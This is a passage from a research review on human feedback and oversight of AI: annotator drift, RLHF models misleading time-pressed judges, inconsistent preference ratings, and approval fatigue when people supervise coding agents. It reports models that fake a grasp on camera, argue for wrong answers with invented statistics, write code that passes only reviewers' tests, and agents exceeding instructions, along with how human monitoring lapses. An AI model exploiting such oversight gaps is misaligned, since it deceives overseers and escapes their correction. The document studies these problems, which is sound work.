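A person's standards also depend on what she has just read. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, she gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than she otherwise might have. If a project puts its most opinionated texts at the end, this effect could easily look like fatigue.

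Standards can also shift between days. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators labelled examples in random order. One annotator labelled 5.6 per cent of recent examples "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, which she labelled on a different day. Her rate was flat within each batch. The rise doesn't look like an effect of tiredness, which should have built up within a batch and gone away before the next, though a plot of the whole project would seem to show growing irritation.

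### Praise that fades

Several early studies found that people who train an agent live, by praising or scolding it as it acts, give less feedback as training goes on. Fatigue is an obvious explanation. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested another explanation, that people judge an action relative to how well the learner has been doing so far.

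The researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green squares. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. For the first two rounds, one group had a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, another had an "alright" dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, and a third had a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route.

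MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback trainers gave on the first step of that third round. All the trainers saw the same step after the same amount of work, so fatigue couldn't explain a difference between groups. The average feedback was +9.8 from trainers whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright all along, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. On average, trainers praised the step only if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior.

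To describe this behaviour, MacGlashan and colleagues use the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and the learner chooses the good one with probability p. Then V is 10p, so the good action has an advantage of 10(1 − p) and the bad one has an advantage of −10p. If a trainer gives praise equal to the advantage, the good action earns 8 points when the learner gets it right 20 per cent of the time, but only 1 point at 90 per cent. Her praise will therefore decline as the learner improves, even if she stays alert.

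Trainers' reactions to mistakes could help tell the two explanations apart. Under the rule, a mistake deserves −9 at 90 per cent, compared with −2 at the start, so an attentive trainer should react more strongly to mistakes as the learner improves. A tired trainer should react less to everything and may let mistakes pass. MacGlashan and colleagues didn't test this, and three short rounds were unlikely to tire anyone.

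Their results don't match the rule exactly, either. A dog that repeats its usual route is doing no better or worse than usual, so its step has an advantage of zero, but trainers of the alright dog gave it −18.3. They apparently also judged the dog against a fixed standard, which is reasonable because they were told to get it there as fast as possible. Still, the experiment shows that a drop in praise isn't enough to diagnose fatigue.

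A learner that misreads a drop in rewards can forget what it was taught. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a small robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball. When they later gave it a single reward for the same behavior, it drove off. The robot used an older method, TAMER, which treats each reward as an estimate of the action's value, so the weaker reward lowered its estimate. A tired trainer who managed only one reward would presumably have caused the same failure.

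### When human labels stop helping

Human comparisons can also become less useful late in training for reasons unrelated to tiredness. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) taught a simulated figure to stand, walk and run using comparisons between pairs of clips of its movements. In one version, 50 people judged which clip in each pair was better. In the other, a program chose the clip that scored higher on a formula for the task. The table shows how well the figure learned, where 1 means it did as well as one trained directly on the formula.

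| Task | First round of labels only: people | First round only: program | After the last round of labels: people | After the last round: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels worked better than the program's when the figure was still moving almost at random, and worse once training had continued past the tenth and last round of labels. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the change, because the labelling was shared among 2,033 people, who gave 138 judgements each on average and could stop at any time. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled to steer the figure closer to the target behaviour because the clips increasingly resembled it. Scoring also favours the program, since the same formula produced its labels and measured success. People's idea of good walking seems to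 have differed from the formula, because the figure they taught to walk ran instead.

Agreement between the human judges rose during the same period, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, even though the labels became less useful for training. Projects often use agreement to monitor quality, but it isn't enough on its own to detect fatigue.

### How to isolate fatigue

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tracked whether people's judgement got worse during a session of preference labelling, though a wider search might find one. Most of the work that discusses fatigue either takes its evidence from other fields or assumes the effect. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of why annotators disagree, names fatigue as one cause but relies largely on research about questionnaires. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a way of assigning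 work to the least tired annotators, but its annotators are simulated and tire after a set number of labels.

Existing datasets are little help in testing this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that these datasets often include timestamps but usually leave out how long the annotator had been working, when they took breaks and what else they had seen. The datasets may not even identify who gave each label. The paper suggests looking for drift within sessions as a sign that stressful conditions push many annotators' labels the same way, but it has no data of its own.

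An experiment could fill this gap. Researchers would hire annotators for a fixed session of, say, four hours and pay them for all of it, so that few would leave when tired. The analysis would include anyone who left early. Each annotator would see the comparisons in her own random order, so that difficult ones would be as likely to come early as late and the influence of whatever she had just read would even out.

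Random order doesn't remove the effect of practice, but breaks can. The researchers would choose half the annotators at random to rest for ten minutes every hour while the others worked straight through. Both groups would do the same number of comparisons and so get the same practice. The effect of fatigue is then

(late accuracy − early accuracy) without breaks − (late accuracy − early accuracy) with breaks

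Suppose annotators without breaks go from 80 to 79 per cent correct, and those with breaks go from 80 to 84. If the breaks keep people fresh, fatigue lowers accuracy by five points, because practice would otherwise have raised it by four. Someone who looked only at the first group would put the effect at one point. If the breaks only partly prevent fatigue, the true effect is larger than five points.

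Annotators shouldn't choose their own breaks, because the most tired people would take the most, and breaks would then seem linked to bad work. Hata and colleagues also cite evidence that people misjudge how much rest they need. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes a precedent for scheduled interruptions, a scheme by Dai and co-workers that occasionally showed crowd workers games and cartoons to keep them engaged. A third group that received a bonus instead of rest would help show whether people had become unable to work well or had only lost motivation.

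To measure accuracy, the researchers could first collect considered judgements from rested people with unlimited time and use these as the right answers. They could also measure consistency by repeating some comparisons without telling the annotator. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated comparisons with the two responses in reverse order, which would expose someone who always favours whichever answer comes first. The time between a comparison and its repeat should be the same early and late in the session, so that remembering the first answer helps equally in both. The same study included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators, but annotators gave the expected rating in 31 of 32 cases, so such checks are probably too easy to reveal moderate fatigue.

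The experiment would have to be fairly large, because people are inconsistent even when they are fresh. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, consistency was 68 per cent overall and 58.6 per cent where the first preference had been slight. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 68 to 63 per cent, researchers would need about 1,400 repeated comparisons from each group, and more if some people are much less consistent than others. If each person repeated 40 comparisons, each group would need at least 35 people. The study of annoying prose had only two annotators, who each repeated 80 labels and gave the same label 61 and 67 times.

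Live training needs one change to this design, since a real learner improves as its trainer tires. Researchers could script the learner's behaviour, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with their dog, to keep its skill constant throughout the session and insert the same mistakes at random times. If trainers who had no breaks corrected those mistakes less often in the fourth hour than in the first, and rested trainers didn't, the learner's progress could not explain the decline.

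## What do people miss when judging long or complex answers?

A rested and conscientious teacher can still give the wrong label if checking an answer takes more time than she has. Suppose an answer makes six factual claims and each takes two minutes to look up. She may not have twelve minutes, but she can quickly see how long and neatly laid out the answer is, how well it reads and how confident it sounds. She will probably rely on these *surface cues* to judge whatever she has no time to check.

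This is often sensible. Suppose 70 per cent of confident answers are correct, but only 50 per cent of hesitant ones. If a teacher compares one of each, and exactly one of them is correct, the confident answer is the correct one with probability

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

Suppose a rater can get 70 per cent of comparisons right by picking the answer that sounds more confident, without checking anything. If a developer then trains a chatbot on her labels, the chatbot can gain by sounding confident all the time. Once its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones, she can't use confidence to tell them apart, and her accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

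### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how far people rely on such cues. They first asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts, such as news summaries and product descriptions, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards the workers thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to do the task lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

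Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, and annotators agreed less about them (0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals, on a scale similar to kappa). This doesn't prove that annotators overlooked the errors, because people may simply mind a refusal more than a wrong detail in a product description.

Hosking and colleagues got better evidence by varying the tone of the texts. They gave the language models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language, and again had crowdworkers mark the errors. Because an instruction about tone can also change how many errors a model makes, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error and used their own verdicts as an estimate of the truth.

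Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. They reported more errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer. Complex language didn't mislead crowdworkers in the same way, since their error counts hardly changed, even though the researchers found fewer errors in complex texts.

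The crowdworkers in the first experiment passed the usual attention check. Some texts answered a different prompt from the one shown, and the crowdworkers rated these below the text beside them over 97 per cent of the time. But they also marked the mismatched texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text either of these things. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick impression of a text and let it influence how they judge everything else about it.

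The experiment's main weaknesses are that accuracy varied along with tone and that the people who estimated the true error rates also had a hypothesis to test. A cleaner design would change only the tone of a text with known errors. The paper's evidence about training is weaker still. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, also sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating, but it differed from them in many other ways. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, whose own model came out as the most "humble".

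### What training does with a blind spot

An early case from robotics shows how a learner can exploit what its teachers can't see. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by having people compare short video clips of their movements. One robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned instead to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges couldn't tell from a flat image how far the hand was from the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

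More time would not have helped these judges, because the clip didn't contain the information they needed. The robot didn't intend to deceive them. It tried many movements during training, which reinforced the ones people approved of, and a fake grasp was apparently easier to find than a real one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether the same thing happens when the judge has all the information but too little time to use it. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks.

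In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who saw the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), so a judge reading at average speed could read about a fifth of one in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, judges earned more for a correct verdict than a wrong one.

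The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and once with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

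| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts by judges, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance.

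Training made the models' mistakes harder to spot, even though the judges tried just as hard. Those judging the reading model used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began in support of one option and ended in support of the other. After training, they supported the wrong option throughout and included invented statistics or selected quotations as evidence. The trained programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, and its code was harder to follow, so they relied more on their tests. One of its programs passed every test a student wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set.

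Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### A disputed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. When they used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, it rated the text insufficient in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't recognise the right answer either, and training could only teach the model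 to argue well. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model ended up choosing the same option about 98 per cent of the time.

They then repeated the training with a newer model, which they let reason before answering, and gave both it and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full passage. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at around 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So the choice of model seems to matter as well as the missing text.

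Wen's team told the critics that they had deliberately limited the information, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could itself have encouraged the dense code that students struggled to read, but they didn't retrain the programming model to check this.

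Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges either, so their criticism doesn't undermine one part of the original result. Judges saw complete passages, and people with three minutes to check a persuasive wrong answer accepted it about two times in three. It is now doubtful whether ordinary training produces models that argue like this. Chandna and colleagues think it could, especially in future models, but that this experiment greatly exaggerates the effect. The dispute also suggests that a model may well learn to be right if that earns approval, but can learn only to persuade when the question is too hard for it or the judge can't tell whether its answer is right.

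### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Wen's judges had too much to read, but people can also be inconsistent about texts that take a few seconds to read. In *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't reflect any preference. Their evidence comes from two public datasets in which the same person rated the same thing twice or rated two similar things.

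In the PRISM project, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and rated the replies. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 rated replies from 8,011 conversations. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data, participants saw replies from up to four models to their opening message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The models had instructions to keep replies under 50 words, partly to prevent length from influencing the ratings. An average reader needs about 13 seconds to read 50 words.

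The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9 per cent of pairs (136 of 683) were inconsistent, as were 35.7 per cent (240 of 673) in PluriHarms.

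Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM cases, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the other cases, the person may have liked one reply better. The PluriHarms figure is based on just seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was clearly worse in four of them. For example, they expected people to object more to a request for schoolchildren's personal details than to one about how a school records grades. Their classification implies that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as they had expected.

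The remaining three pairs better show how much wording matters, because the researchers considered the two requests in each pair equivalent. Here 29 per cent of ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17 per cent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. People were much more consistent when the requests were easy to understand. Only 5 per cent gave ratings more than 30 points apart to a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 24 per cent for the reactor requests.

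### Forty-four repeats

The most striking examples come from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated exactly the same reply from the same model more than once, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no preference to report | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| She formed a preference on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
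| She was confused or read carelessly | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 |
| She had a real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he found that people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave largely unrelated answers, which he called *non-attitudes*. The idea of preferences made on the spot comes from research on decision-making, where the psychologist Paul Slovic and others showed that people often build a preference from whatever comes to mind when asked. The reply about Kanye West might seem balanced one day and evasive another.

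This sample is small, and it can't show how common any of these causes is. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the sample leaves out the repeats that people scored consistently. They also couldn't observe what anyone was thinking. They coded each case by its type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether standards of judgement could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They then made an overall judgement.

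All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, came out as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as support for their categories, but the result partly follows from their earlier decision that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting.

There are more ordinary explanations for the greeting. People could give a polite reply to "Hello" 50 because it is merely adequate, or 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and the slider came with no guidance about which to choose. The score may also depend on the other replies on the screen. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), another analysis of PRISM, removed 670 replies of fewer than three words, most of them one-word outputs from a single model. A standard greeting would look much better next to one of those than next to three livelier replies. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and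 colleagues describe also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have left it there.

### Is it just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues reject the objection that inconsistent annotators weren't paying attention. They say that annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently are still inconsistent on other items, though they give no figures for this. They also point out that inconsistency depends on the wording and type of content, whereas lapses of attention should occur at random.

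Neither argument rules out limited attention. Passing an easy check shows only that someone wasn't ignoring the task. Hosking's crowdworkers noticed over 97 per cent of the mismatched texts and still missed factual errors in confident prose. Lapses in attention needn't be random either. A person who skims a technical request reacts to whatever words stand out, so her score will depend on its wording. Only one of the two reactor requests contains the phrase "ignoring alarms", which sounds dangerous even to someone who knows nothing about reactors. Failing to understand the rest of the request is a separate problem, caused by a lack of knowledge.

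The classification also makes inattention look rarer than it may be. Ghafouri and colleagues blamed careless reading when someone gave a decent score to an obviously broken reply, but they were likely to classify a careless low score for a good reply as a non-attitude, meaning the person had no real preference. One annotator gave an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) two scores, 89 and 15. The researchers concluded she had no real preference, but she may equally have misread the reply or moved the slider the wrong way.

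The short replies do support the researchers' view, because people have enough time and memory to judge a greeting. The overload that Wen's judges faced therefore can't explain the problem with those replies. Satisficing still could, since a greeting gives people little reason to think about the score.

### Which verdicts change?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms requests. They measured inconsistency differently here. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

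inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her scores

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's scores varied as much within a theme as among random requests. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too lenient.

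A high ratio can also reflect careful judgement. Suppose a dataset contains five requests about self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a demand for instructions. An annotator who scores all five between 90 and 100 has a low ratio. One who scores the parent's question 10 and the demand 100 has a high ratio and a lower average, though she has arguably read the requests more closely. Filtering by this measure could remove people who distinguish between requests, along with people whose values make them more lenient.

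The 18.6 per cent figure is also doubtful. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote. Drawing them only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3 per cent. Drawing them only from the less consistent half changed another 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the 18.6 per cent figure may combine them. Even 11.3 per cent is probably higher than the rate in most datasets, because Li and colleagues chose borderline requests, where a small shift in scores is enough to reverse a majority. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

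Repeating items and paying bonuses could separate these explanations, as well as help to isolate fatigue. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. If a bonus made randomly chosen annotators more consistent, inattention was at least partly to blame for their inconsistency. If other annotators had a "no preference" button and used it mainly on the items that people usually score inconsistently, that would be evidence of non-attitudes.

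## How well can a person supervise an agent while it works?

An agent keeps working while a teacher judges it, whereas a text stays the same. By the time she notices a mistake, the agent may have deleted a file or sent a message that nobody can take back.

A person can supervise an agent in three ways. If she watches it continuously and steps in when something looks wrong, the limit is how well she can stay vigilant when almost everything she sees is harmless. If she approves its actions one at a time, the limit is *habituation*, the tendency to stop considering each new request after seeing many harmless ones. If she lets it finish and reviews the result, the limit is reading time. People mix these methods. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that practitioners also set rules in advance, and that they supervised more or less closely depending on risk,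 the importance of the task, trust and time pressure.

### Four and a half hours of Atari

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, worked out how much human time it takes to watch an agent continuously. They wanted the agent to learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic error. Reinforcement learning alone can't do this, because the agent has to try a bad action before it can learn that the action is bad.

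Two researchers slowed down Atari games so that they could check each action a learning agent chose before the game carried it out. If an action would cause a catastrophe, they blocked it, substituted a safe one, and penalized the agent. After 4.5 hours, the team trained a classifier to imitate these decisions, and the classifier took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

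Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose some outcomes to forbid. In Pong the paddle couldn't go near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders the agent couldn't shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it couldn't lose a life on the first level. An agent could avoid all of these by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Many real disasters begin long before anyone can see them coming, so a last-moment correction would be too late.

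The method prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 each. In Road Runner it only reduced deaths, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, and an earlier version had done much worse. An agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and the classifier apparently didn't recognise the danger in that unfamiliar position.

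The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell by a factor of 20. Even motivated experts working a single short shift had made enough errors to remove most of the classifier's protection. The paper doesn't establish whether those errors came from lapses of attention or slow reactions.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

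C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time she needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations she sees for each catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. But ρ was low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone that well from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimate at least a year.

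These estimates assume that the overseer's attention never declines. At 0.8 seconds per observation, a ρ of 100,000 means one attempted catastrophe every 22 hours, but the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring, sets in within the first half hour. As the agent improves, it attempts catastrophes less often, so the overseer has to watch longer for each chance to correct it and is more likely to miss that chance.

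She couldn't stop once the agent had learned, either. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting, since an agent that no longer made a mistake gradually forgot why it shouldn't. Robotics still relies heavily on human watchers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most systems of this kind leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives those jobs to a second learned agent and keeps the person as a backup.

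### Right 99.9 per cent of the time

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

The bias tends to grow as the machine becomes more reliable, and arithmetic explains much of why. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent proposes is bad. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every bad action. A careful reviewer who catches every bad action but wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the good ones is right 99.0 per cent of the time. She also holds up the work needlessly about ten times for each bad action she stops. An employer who judged reviewers by accuracy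 or speed would therefore prefer the one who approves everything.

Checking also becomes a worse use of time as the agent improves. If one action in 1,000 is bad and each check takes 30 seconds, the careful reviewer spends more than eight hours to stop one bad action. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, she spends 83 hours. She should therefore check less as the agent improves, unless the possible damage is very large, so some of what looks like bias is sensible. But she can't easily tell how much less to check. Even when one action in 1,000 is bad, there is a 61 per cent chance that she will see none in 500 requests, so her own experience will often suggest that the agent is perfect.

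A more reliable agent can make people safer overall even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an agent used to propose ten bad actions per 1,000 and its reviewer caught half, so five got through. If it now proposes one per 1,000 and she catches only 5 per cent, an average of 0.95 gets through. The harm is much lower, even though she now stops very few bad actions. This may not hold if the remaining errors are much more serious than the old ones, or if someone deliberately gets the agent to misbehave.

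In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents also erodes, over time, the critical judgement needed to supervise them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the more an automated system does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. Their evidence on agents is early, and some of it is developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Bainbridge's point about practice is better supported. According to the Straits Times column, airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep up their skills.

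### What people do with permission requests

Many people supervise coding agents every day. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of requests, which it attributed to "approval fatigue". A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

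Most of an agent's requests may deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex does most of its work in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and needs permission to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 would have interrupted the user to ask for approval, and an automated reviewer refused seven of those 720. If the reviewer was roughly right, a perfectly attentive person would have approved about 99 per cent of the requests.

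To test whether people read an agent's requests, someone has to show them one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

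Of the evidence available, this result comes closest to directly measuring how supervision gets worse during a session, but it doesn't establish the cause. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved without reading from the start. The result also can't separate fatigue from habituation, because every earlier request was routine.

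Five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests, so a long session can explain only a small part of the failure. Perhaps they were already in the habit of approving requests in their ordinary work. They may also have cared less because the code wasn't theirs, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing human approval with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The reviewer did less well in Anthropic's earlier test on harder material, where it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The company conceded that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression".

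Experiments can also make people look more alert than they are if bad actions come up too often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), seven of the 18 actions that participants dealt with went beyond what the agent should have done, more than a third, which gave participants good reason to stay suspicious. Anthropic's testers encountered one problem in a whole session, which is closer to normal use.

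The same users who approve 97 per cent of commands reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. They may pay more attention to plans because plans are less frequent and easier to understand than shell commands. But plans also depend more on personal preference, so a rejection may mean only that the user wanted the work done another way.

Many people avoid the interruptions by turning off some or all permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. An agent that requests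 permission too often can therefore end up with less supervision than one that rarely does.

These approvals can also mislead a learner. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Mitchell and colleagues describe the risk of a loop in which developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them. The agent then learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely. They don't claim to have observed this loop.

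### Reviewing the finished work

A person who reviews finished work can set her own pace, but she still has to read it, and agents write quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

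The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the growth figure start from roughly the same period, the number of changes that received no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if she could read only a fixed amount carefully and approved the rest. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

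The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if overloaded reviewers had let more faulty code through. The share that engineers merged stayed about the same. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues point out that the flat merge rate means little, because it would also stay flat if reviewers approved everything. The reversals are better evidence. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer of them. Or human review may never have caught many serious faults, so losing some of it made little difference. But reversals are a coarse measure. They miss security holes and hard-to-maintain code, and someone has to notice a fault before the code is reversed, which may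 take longer when fewer people have read it. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop. Their company was also unusually well suited to AI, with many new projects and unlimited budgets for the tools.

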